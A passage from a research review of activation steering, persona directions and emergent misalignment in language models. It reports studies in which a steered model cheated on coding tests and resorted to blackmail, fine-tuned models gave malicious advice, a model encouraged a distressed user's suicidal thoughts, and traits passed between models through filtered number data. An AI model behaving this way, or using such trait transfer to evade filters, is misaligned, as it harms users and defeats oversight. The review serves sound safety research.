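a = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

This direction is a difference in means, like a persona vector, but it contrasts the assistant with all other roles. It closely resembles the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference in means for other models, because the direction of greatest variation may not always involve the assistant.

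Analysts and consultants lie towards the assistant's end of the main direction, and hermits, ghosts and whales towards the other. A related measure is how closely each role's vector matches the activation of the default assistant. These are the roles at the two extremes:

| Model | Least like the assistant | Most like the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist | Generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer |
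| Qwen 3 32B | Poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch being | Interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot | Generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer |

Roles were arranged along the main direction in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. This arrangement also seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. For Gemma, the researchers repeated the analysis on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and found nearly identical main directions. This suggests that the contrast between a consultant and a bard comes largely from ordinary text and not from safety training. However, the base model was processing answers that the trained model had written, so the test doesn't show that it would play the roles in the same way.

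### Harm along the axis

Steering a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more willing to take on other identities. A model that would normally say it was an AI able to give legal information might instead claim to be a lawyer. When pushed further, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more reliably harmless when given persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around safety training by having the model play a character who would comply.

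Models also drift along the axis without steering. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept them near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved further from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation leaves its normal range along the axis. With a scaled to length 1 and τ as the lower limit of that range, the operation amounts to:

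h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · a) a

Suppose the axis is a = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is τ = 3. The activation (2, 1, 0) lies only 0.6 along the axis, so the cap adds 2.4a to bring it to 3, giving (2, 2.44, 1.92). Capping leaves an activation unchanged if it already lies 3 or more along the axis, whereas an ordinary steering vector would shift it too. Capping reduced harmful and bizarre responses without reducing the models' capabilities, and it kept Llama from responding as badly in the conversation with the distressed user.

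The axis measures how unlike an assistant a character is, not how harmful it is. In the table, Gemma's poet lies at the same extreme as its zealot and narcissist, and Llama's fool and procrastinator also lie at that extreme. A poet differs from an assistant in how it talks, and a narcissist differs mostly in what it cares about, but the axis doesn't separate the two. Lu and colleagues also describe drift as leading to "harmful or bizarre" behaviour, which groups safety problems with behaviour that is merely odd.

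Distance from the assistant can still predict harm. Suppose that 1 in 100 characters near the assistant is dangerous, compared with 20 in 100 far away. A distant character is then twenty times as likely to be dangerous, though 80% of distant characters are harmless. A cap on that distance is useful because it keeps the model away from the whole region. But it would presumably also restrict harmless characters, such as a bard, and tests of general ability might not show the loss.

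Among Qwen's other main directions, the third comes closest to separating harmful roles from harmless ones. Caregivers, counselors and healers lie at one end, and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. This direction is perpendicular to the first by construction, so how caring a role is can vary separately from how unlike an assistant it is. But the robot also lies among the saboteurs, and Lu and colleagues tentatively read the direction as running from empathetic to blunt. In Llama, the corresponding end includes robots and mathematicians as well as a virus. Gemma's third direction instead separates solitary roles from sociable ones.

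The models may still have a direction for harmfulness, even though none of these three clearly represents it. The method finds the directions along which roles vary most, and harmfulness may account for only a small part of the variation among roles as different as poet, consultant and sea monster. A better test would be to have people rate the roles for harmfulness, then subtract the average vector of the harmless roles from that of the harmful ones. If the resulting direction also separated harmful from harmless new roles at each distance from the assistant, the models would have a direction for harmfulness that the Assistant Axis doesn't capture.

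### Desperation and cheating

A direction that represents an everyday concept can also lead to harmful acts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including desperation, which most people would consider unpleasant but not wicked.

In one experiment, the model kept failing the tests on a coding task and could cheat by writing code that produced the expected answers without solving the problem. Activity along the desperation direction reportedly grew just before the model cheated. When the researchers increased that activity, the rate of cheating reportedly rose from about 5% to about 70%. Emotion vectors also influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail.

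If these figures are right, they are better evidence of a causal role than most of the clamping demonstrations, because the direction was also active when the model cheated without steering. The size of the increase is harder to interpret without knowing what effect other vectors of the same length have. A model that cheats more often under pressure also need not represent cheating as part of desperation. It may have learned from text that desperate people do things they would otherwise avoid, and cheat because it predicts that a desperate character would.

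Unpleasant emotions also don't all affect behavior in the same way. Nervousness made Qwen2.5-7B slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because a nervous character hesitates, while a desperate one has run out of options. The comparison with desperation is loose because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that someone screening vectors for danger would have to test what each one does in a given situation, since "nervous" and "desperate" sound about equally worrying.

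## Traits that training puts in

A steering vector stops affecting a model as soon as the researcher stops adding it. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, changes the weights, so the resulting trait lasts. Training can adjust millions of weights in any combination that fits the examples, and the result need not look like an added vector. To see what it does look like, researchers can run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and take the average difference:

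Δ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before it)

This calculation always returns a vector, as a difference in means does, so getting one doesn't show that it produces the trait. Better tests are whether adding Δ to the original model reproduces the trait, and whether taking Δ out of the fine-tuned model removes it. Researchers have run such tests on models that learned to prefer cats and on models that became broadly malicious.

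### A preference for cats, passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on those numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too.

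In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns a single steering vector. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. In one example, a system prompt told the teacher that it loved cats, and the researchers filtered out anything in its number sequences linked to cats, including the number 9, because cats are said to have nine lives. They trained each student on 10,000 sequences with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In one set of runs, Qwen students named the cat as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training.

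The researchers computed two vectors from the same number prompts:

v_teacher = (original model told to love cats) − (original model with a neutral prompt)

v_student = (student with a neutral prompt) − (original model with a neutral prompt)

Each term is an average activation. The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training. For students trained on numbers from a neutrally prompted teacher, it stayed around 0.1. Vectors for different traits could resemble each other just because they all came from number prompts, so the researchers also subtracted the part the traits shared. The vectors for matching teachers and students remained very similar after this, while the cosine for mismatched pairs was typically near zero.

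Adding v_student to the original model made it favour the animal without any fine-tuning. Adding v_teacher could also largely replace the teacher's prompt. When the researchers added it to the original model while the model wrote numbers, with no instruction about cats, students trained on those numbers acquired the preference.

Numbers can carry a preference because a vector has more than one effect. The vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which digits it is likely to write next, for reasons unrelated to cats. A filter can remove references to cats but not these small shifts. The student can reproduce the shifts by learning the vector behind them, which also gives it the preference. To check this, Blank and colleagues added v_teacher to the original Qwen model and measured how well the model then predicted the teacher's numbers. Adding the vector improved the predictions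 about 32% as much as the full cat prompt did.

A vector's effect on digits depends on the model, so on this account the trait should not pass between different models. It did not pass from the 7-billion-parameter teacher to Qwen models of four other sizes, whose preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points after training on the teacher's numbers.

### Learning the vector without showing the trait

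Some animal preferences did not transfer even between copies of the same model. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had teacher vectors that never produced the preference in direct steering, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Across all 16, how well a vector steered correlated with how well the preference transferred (0.752). The peacock vector steered well, but the student needed ten passes through the data, instead of two, to acquire the preference.

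Blank and colleagues then chose the vectors themselves, to separate the vector from the trait. Five reliably produced a trait in the teacher: happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean English, an interest in nature, and conciseness. Two others, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, produced those traits less than 20% of the time. The rest were random vectors and randomly chosen SAE features. They steered a teacher with each vector, had it write numbers, and trained a student on those numbers.

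The researchers measured how far and in what direction the student's activations had moved from the original model's, then compared this shift with that of its steered teacher. As baselines, they compared the student with a teacher steered by a random vector and with one steered by a different trait's vector. Students learned their own teacher's vector in every case, even when it was random. But their answers changed recognisably only if the vector also worked in direct steering, so a direction installed by training is not necessarily a trait.

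The training method may explain part of this simple result. LoRA limits how the weights can change, which could favour something as simple as one added vector. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, animal preferences did not transfer in any of three models, and students learned chosen vectors more weakly. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. The preference for cats transferred with Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, but not with plain gradient descent, even when the student fitted the numbers about as well. Another team got transfer with plain gradient descent by tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate this.

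### Why thousands of examples

If the student only has to learn one vector, it's surprising that demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples. Small datasets might contain too little information about the vector, or enough information but too much noise. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training students either on the numbers a teacher had written or on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly from the probabilities, but recovery from the written numbers fell well short even after tens of thousands.

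Their explanation starts from the first update to the student's vector, which points approximately along

FΔ_T − ξ

where Δ_T is the teacher's vector, ξ is the random error from seeing only one sampled number at each position, and F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly a step in each direction changes the predicted numbers. Suppose Δ_T = (1, 1), and F has a value of 1 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second. Without noise, the first update points along (1, 0.01), whose cosine with Δ_T is only about 0.71. Later updates gradually fill in the second coordinate, because the student's predictions are still slightly wrong without it.

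They also amplify the noise. For a coordinate with Fisher value λ and a dataset of N tokens, the typical error eventually approaches 1/√(Nλ). With 100 tokens, that is 0.1 for the first coordinate but 1 for the second, which is as large as the student's target value. With 10,000 tokens, the errors fall to 0.01 and 0.1.

The experiments fitted this account. With 500 sequences, the student's vector was most accurate after 100 updates and then got worse. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and 880 updates. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts, as expected if the problem is noise.

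All five traits in this study were preferences for animals. The student could learn only a vector, so the study can't show that ordinary fine-tuning would produce one. Still, the mathematics doesn't depend on what the vector means. If the account also holds for malice, the amount of data needed should depend on how strongly the malicious vector affects the numbers, not on how much harm it does.

### From bad advice to general malice

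Emergent misalignment starts with training data that are more obviously bad. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning did not cause the effect simply by removing refusals learned in safety training.

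To look for the cause, the researchers used an SAE with about 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. They measured which features became more active after fine-tuning, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding one of these features to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

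Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many characters from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice fits the fine-tuning data, so strengthening that character reduces the model's training error, but the character also has other bad habits. The preference for cats has a similar explanation, since the easiest way to fit narrow data again changes behaviour elsewhere. The two cases differ in how the data is linked to the trait. Bad advice and crime go together in stories and in life, whereas the link between cats and particular digits exists only inside one model.

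A harmful trait's vector can also become more active without the trait showing in the model's answers. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, but the models still scored 0% for misalignment. They began giving misaligned answers only when the share of bad data reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%.

The researchers trained their SAE before the fine-tuning, so it could detect that existing features had grown stronger but not that a new direction had formed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method. It found that fine-tuning amplified a small set of persona features in four open models, and that steering with these features could increase or reduce misalignment.

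Finding the structure before fine-tuning, and then showing that fine-tuning depends on it, would be better evidence that the structure comes first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tried this in Qwen2.5-14B. The original model read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf used these differences to extract four perpendicular directions for each of four subjects. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

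Adding the shared directions to the original model made it misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length did not. So at least this one model already had the directions. But it had also already been trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the directions came from that training or from the earlier training on ordinary text.

### One direction or several?

A single vector reproduced much of the preference for cats, while Wang and colleagues list ten features for misalignment. The different counts may come from the methods rather than from whether the trait is harmful. Averaging always gives one vector, which an SAE may split into several features.

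Researchers who use averages to study misalignment also find a single effective direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took the average difference between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found one effective direction in each of four small models trained on insecure code.

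Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets had similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the average for the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. A model that gives few misaligned answers provides a noisier average, which could lower the cosine. But when the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned, and noise is a less likely explanation for that result.

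The features in GPT-4o also suggest that emergent misalignment has more than one form. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice mainly activated features for sarcasm, and training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. A preference for cats is a much narrower thing to measure, so it probably wouldn't need as many features.

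### Harmful behaviour and self-description

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether a model that behaves badly also describes itself as bad. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each copy which of two AI systems it resembled, one aligned and one misaligned. The copies trained on bad financial, medical and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, though they also gave many harmful answers. A malicious persona that shapes both a model's behavior and its self-description would explain the first group's results but not the second's.

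The researchers also computed two directions in each model. One separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the other separated answers in which the model rated itself misaligned from those in which it rated itself aligned. The cosine between the two directions was close to zero in all six models, and a classifier trained to detect one did not reliably detect the other.

Weckauff and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The harm direction comes from answers about subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities, while the self-assessment direction comes from ratings and choices between labels. Texts this different could give nearly perpendicular directions even if the model used related information for both. The self-assessment direction may also partly represent which label or number the model has just written, because the activations are averages over its reply.

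This complicates the comparison with cats, because the main test of subliminal learning, asking the student to name its favourite animal, relies on self-report. In the harmful case, the closest counterpart is the model's description of itself, not its harmful behaviour. Students that learned to write haiku are a better match for models that learned to behave badly. When Blank and colleagues asked one of these students to describe a river, it answered with a haiku and didn't mention any preference for haiku.

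### How far the effects spread

Subliminal learning transfers a trait between very different tasks, from number sequences to questions about animals, but the researchers scored the student models only for the trait they were trying to transmit. A preference for cats could have side effects that nobody measured. When the researchers steered too strongly towards an animal, the model also named it when asked for its least favourite, which looks more like a fixation than a preference, so they chose steering strengths that kept such answers below 10%.

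Emergent misalignment affects many subjects, but not equally. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning data, then scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data tended to get less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no such trend. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that they could use activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

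This trend suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice does not work exactly like adding one constant vector, or like a system prompt that changes the model's character everywhere. But it doesn't rule out a constant vector, which can have different effects on different prompts. None of these studies measured whether the preference for cats also weakens with distance from the training data.

The effects of harmful data also transfer more easily between models. The digits that pass on a preference for cats don't do so to a different model, but any capable model can recognise bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that instruction-and-answer pairs written by one model could misalign another. Web documents about villains did not cause misalignment, although pairs based on the same content did, so the form of the data matters as well as its subject. Similarly,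 when Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

### Does removing the direction remove the trait?

To remove the learned preference, Blank and colleagues reset the student's activation along the direction u of v_student, scaled to length 1, to its value in the original model:

h′ = h + ((h_0 − h) · u) u

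Here h is the student's activation and h_0 is the original model's activation on the same text. If h = (5, 2), h_0 = (1, 3) and u = (1, 0), the result is (1, 2), so everything else that the student learned stays in place. This intervention removed more than half of the acquired behaviour in the main experiment, and more than 80% when the teacher had itself learned to like cats through fine-tuning. Removing v_teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. The researchers don't claim that the direction accounts for the whole effect.

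Wang and colleagues instead subtracted a multiple of a feature's direction from GPT-4o's activations, which can push an activation well past where it was before fine-tuning. A large drop in misalignment after such a push doesn't prove that the direction was producing the trait. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, illustrates this with a feature for the ordinary assistant persona that had become less active in misaligned models. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all of them, with almost no loss of coherence. Turning down the best of these protective features in the original model often had only limited success in making it misaligned. Malice can therefore be suppressed by strengthening a different feature, and the same might be true of a preference for cats.

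Throughout fine-tuning, Nadaf removed the directions he had found in the original model, so that the model could not use them while it learned. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Perhaps that behaviour depends on the same directions, or perhaps the intervention just blocked learning from those examples. Removing the directions from the weights after training left the misalignment in place, so removing a direction that a model needs to acquire a trait doesn't necessarily remove the trait once the model has learned it.

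Further training may be more practical. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code, the narrow habit that had produced the broader misalignment.

### Odd tastes and bad medical advice

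The main experiments on cats used open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, while those on misalignment used GPT-4o and models with 14 to 32 billion, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly. Li, Dai and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and another on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

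Training on the odd tastes also produced emergent misalignment, an effect that Woodruff had reported in 2025. The misalignment directions in the two copies had an average cosine of 0.80, so harmless and harmful training data can lead to much the same harmful direction. But because each direction separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, the result doesn't show whether the taste for bad music has a direction like that of malice. Testing that would require a separate direction for the taste itself.

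It isn't obvious why training a model on strange tastes in music should make it malicious. Someone who claims to love out-of-tune recorders sounds sarcastic, so the training may strengthen a sarcastic character, which would fit the features found in GPT-4o. Li, Dai and colleagues think the format matters more, because both datasets resemble ordinary conversation. When they rewrote the tastes as short computer programs, the average cosine similarity with the medical direction fell to −0.12.

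A harmless habit can also appear in training by accident, as the goblins did in OpenAI's models. The models acquired that habit through training rewards, but this doesn't show whether a single direction carries it or whether removing that direction would stop it. The assistant feature in GPT-4o may be connected to such habits, since turning it down made the original model's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI speculates that training a model into any new persona, harmless or not, involves suppressing the default one, but has tested this only for misaligned personas.

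## How a model reacts to an injected trait

A steered model keeps its ordinary tendencies while the vector pushes it towards something else. Some models sometimes break off partway through an off-topic answer and return to the question, or report, when asked, that something has been added to their activations. If an injected fixation worked just like the model's own dispositions, we might expect the model to carry on with it instead.

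### Breaking off an off-topic answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering them towards unrelated subjects. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for human body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second lost points because it still included a law from optics.

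Some features need a stronger boost than others, so the researchers set the boost separately for each one, at the level where first attempts scored 30 on average. Weaker steering leaves the model little to correct, while under stronger steering it just repeats itself. Successful corrections were most common just below the chosen level.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved it in about half of those cases, a success rate of 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had success rates below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether the difference between models comes from size, design or training. They counted only explicit restarts, so the success rates leave out responses that returned to the question without one.

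Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed a digression raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

### Which features contribute to self-correction?

To find features involved in these corrections, the researchers compared questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to other questions. They found 26 features, which they call latents, that responded differently to the two kinds of pair. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity changed successful corrections from 3.8% to 4.2%, which is within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features reduced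 successful corrections from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only about three responses, from 12 to 9.

McKenzie and colleagues no longer call these features off-topic detectors. The features' automatic labels are unreliable, and many describe other things, such as definitions of technical terms or hesitation in speech. About half the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. On the new questions, removing only the features that were less active on off-topic text also made corrections rarer, which simple off-topic detection wouldn't explain. The researchers claim only that the set of features contributes to explicit self-correction.

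A model may also restart in reaction to the text rather than to the vector. To test this, the researchers had an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue the openings of off-topic answers as if it had written them. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of its responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes it harder for the model to correct itself well.

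Steering continues after the restart, so the model still has to stay on topic. On a separate relevance score, steered text scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after a relevant opening of similar length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's wording, which could guide the model better than other relevant text, or from processes inside the model that counteract the vector.

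### Noticing an injected concept

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether training could make models notice steering directly. They fine-tuned seven models to say whether a concept had been injected and to name it. The training examples included concept vectors, random vectors and untouched activations, and some prompts suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model raised a false alarm on untouched activations, but Gemma 2 9B mistook 6% of random vectors for concepts.

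Their statistical model of the problem gives the strength of the signal available to an ideal detector that knows which vector to look for:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the injected vector, α is its strength, and Σ describes how much activations ordinarily vary in each direction. Suppose the first number in an activation typically varies by 1 and the second by 4. A push of length 2 gives a signal of 2 along the first but only 0.5 along the second. If a model's activations ordinarily vary less along a malice direction than along a humour direction, malice would be easier to detect at the same strength, even if the model had no specific defence against harm.

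However, the trained detectors did not respond to every unusual injected vector. In Gemma, they detected at least 64% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3.

Detecting a vector also didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. In all five, the version trained to detect injected vectors gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original. Training raised Gemma's rate from 14.1% to 39.6%. The rates differ partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

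Some models detect injections without such training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that "thoughts" might be injected into their activations and asked what they noticed. Claude Opus 4.1 identified a vector for text in capitals before its own output could have revealed the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms.

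The same study injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, which detected 39% of them at a strength of 4 and raised no false alarms. The base model claimed to detect something about 40% of the time with or without an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell whether a concept had been injected appeared during preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another.

In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "No", while "evidence carriers" respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the 200 strongest gates to their unsteered activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Both a model's report that it notices something and its default denial are therefore partly products of its training.

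A model's activations can also contain evidence of an injection that the model doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied noticing anything, although its activations contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's failure to report an injected trait is therefore weak evidence that it has taken the trait as its own.

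### Do models resist harmful traits more?

Nobody seems to have tested whether models resist harmful traits more than harmless ones at matched strength. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content as an open question. They also removed features with abstract labels, including many about an assistant's manner, because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. Their results therefore concern fixations on concrete subjects and provide little evidence about flattery or cheerfulness. The detection studies mostly used words like "bread" and "trees". Fonseca Rivera and Africa's test concepts included "betrayal" and "mercy", but they reported detection rates for groups of concepts rather than for each one.

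The closest evidence comes from studies that steered several traits with the same coefficients. These are scores out of 100 from *PERSONA* for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Steered towards | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

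Judges from three companies gave similarly low scores for self-interest, so one judge's bias can't explain the result. The researchers attribute it to safety training. But carelessness, which is also undesirable, rose almost to the top of the scale, while solitude, which is harmless, rose much less. The self-interest vector could instead represent the trait poorly, perhaps because the model wrote weak examples of it.

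The paper's human validation also casts doubt on the gap. Three experts rated 20 answers for each trait, produced at strengths between −1 and 2, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 2.38 for self-interest and 2.22 for carelessness. GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores appear in the table, averaged 2.35 and 2.15 on the same answers. The questions and scale differed from those in the main test, but a strong resistance to self-interest should have shown up in both.

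Zeng and colleagues report a clearer example of a model resisting a harmful trait. Because gpt-oss-20b had refused to write evil examples, they took an evil vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 61.6. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 44.4, so many answers must have been near one end of the scale or the other.

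When gpt-oss-20b still refused, the refusal began in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model detected that its reasoning was heading towards harmful content and changed direction. This resembles Llama's restarts, as does the self-condemnation that interrupted Claude's racist tirade when researchers clamped its hatred feature. But OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to consult safety policies in its reasoning, so it may react the same way to harmful text from any source. Zeng and colleagues did not report whether it interrupted itself when they steered it towards a harmless trait such as hyperbole.

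Trained refusals could make a harmful trait look as if it had a different form inside the model. They may also suppress reports of harmless injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection at an injection strength of 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The paper suggests that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. A low detection rate for a harmful concept might therefore reflect a trained tendency not to report it.

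Another possible cause is distance from a model's usual outputs, which could explain why a model breaks off both malicious answers and answers about body positions. Detection rates also vary widely among harmless concepts. At the same strength, Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. If a study compares only one harmful concept with one harmless concept, either could have the higher rate by chance.

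Matching the strength of the injections is also difficult. Suppose two vectors of equal length raise humour by 40 points and malice by 10. The model may be resisting malice, or the malice vector may represent its trait less accurately. Researchers could strengthen the malice vector until both traits rise by 40 points, but this would hide any resistance that only lowers the score. They could still compare how often the model breaks off mid-response.

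A good test would use many harmful and harmless traits, and pair each harmful trait with a harmless one that is equally unusual for the model, such as malice with a goofy manner. It would repeat the experiment on a version of the model without safety training. It would also give the unsteered model the same malicious and goofy openings, to measure how much of the reaction comes from the text alone.

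### What resistance shows

When Llama returns to the question despite the vector, its ordinary tendency to answer questions is still active. A clamp adds to such tendencies without replacing them, so its effect depends on which of them are active. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for example, steering along one direction raised the model's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9 under a prompt for an evil persona. Under the ordinary assistant persona, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The researchers conclude that the direction amplifies whichever persona is active. A flat score can therefore mean that the vector contained no evil trait, rather than that the model resisted one.

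Training can also change a model's tendency to correct a trait. A model trained on bad advice may acquire a malicious direction and also become less likely to stop after producing malicious text. If so, it would continue where a steered model would stop, even if the same direction were active in both. This difference would come from the processes that correct the trait, so it would not show that the trait itself takes a different form. The same could be true of a harmless habit, such as OpenAI's models mentioning goblins.

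Researchers could look for this change without steering by giving the original model and the fine-tuned one the same malicious opening to continue and counting how often each breaks off. If the fine-tuned model broke off less often, training would have weakened the correction as well as strengthening the trait. Repeating the test with a harmless habit would show whether the weakening is specific to harmful traits.

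## What steering evidence can and cannot show

Because researchers can bring out both humour and malice by adding a vector, it is tempting to conclude that humour and malice are the same kind of thing inside a model. Written out in full, the inference has three premises:

1. Adding a vector to a model's activations induces both harmless and harmful traits.
2. If a vector induces a trait, the model represents the trait with that vector.
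3. Traits that a model represents in the same form differ only in degree.

The argument is weakest at its last step, but the first two premises also need more support than steering experiments usually provide.

### Does steering induce a trait?

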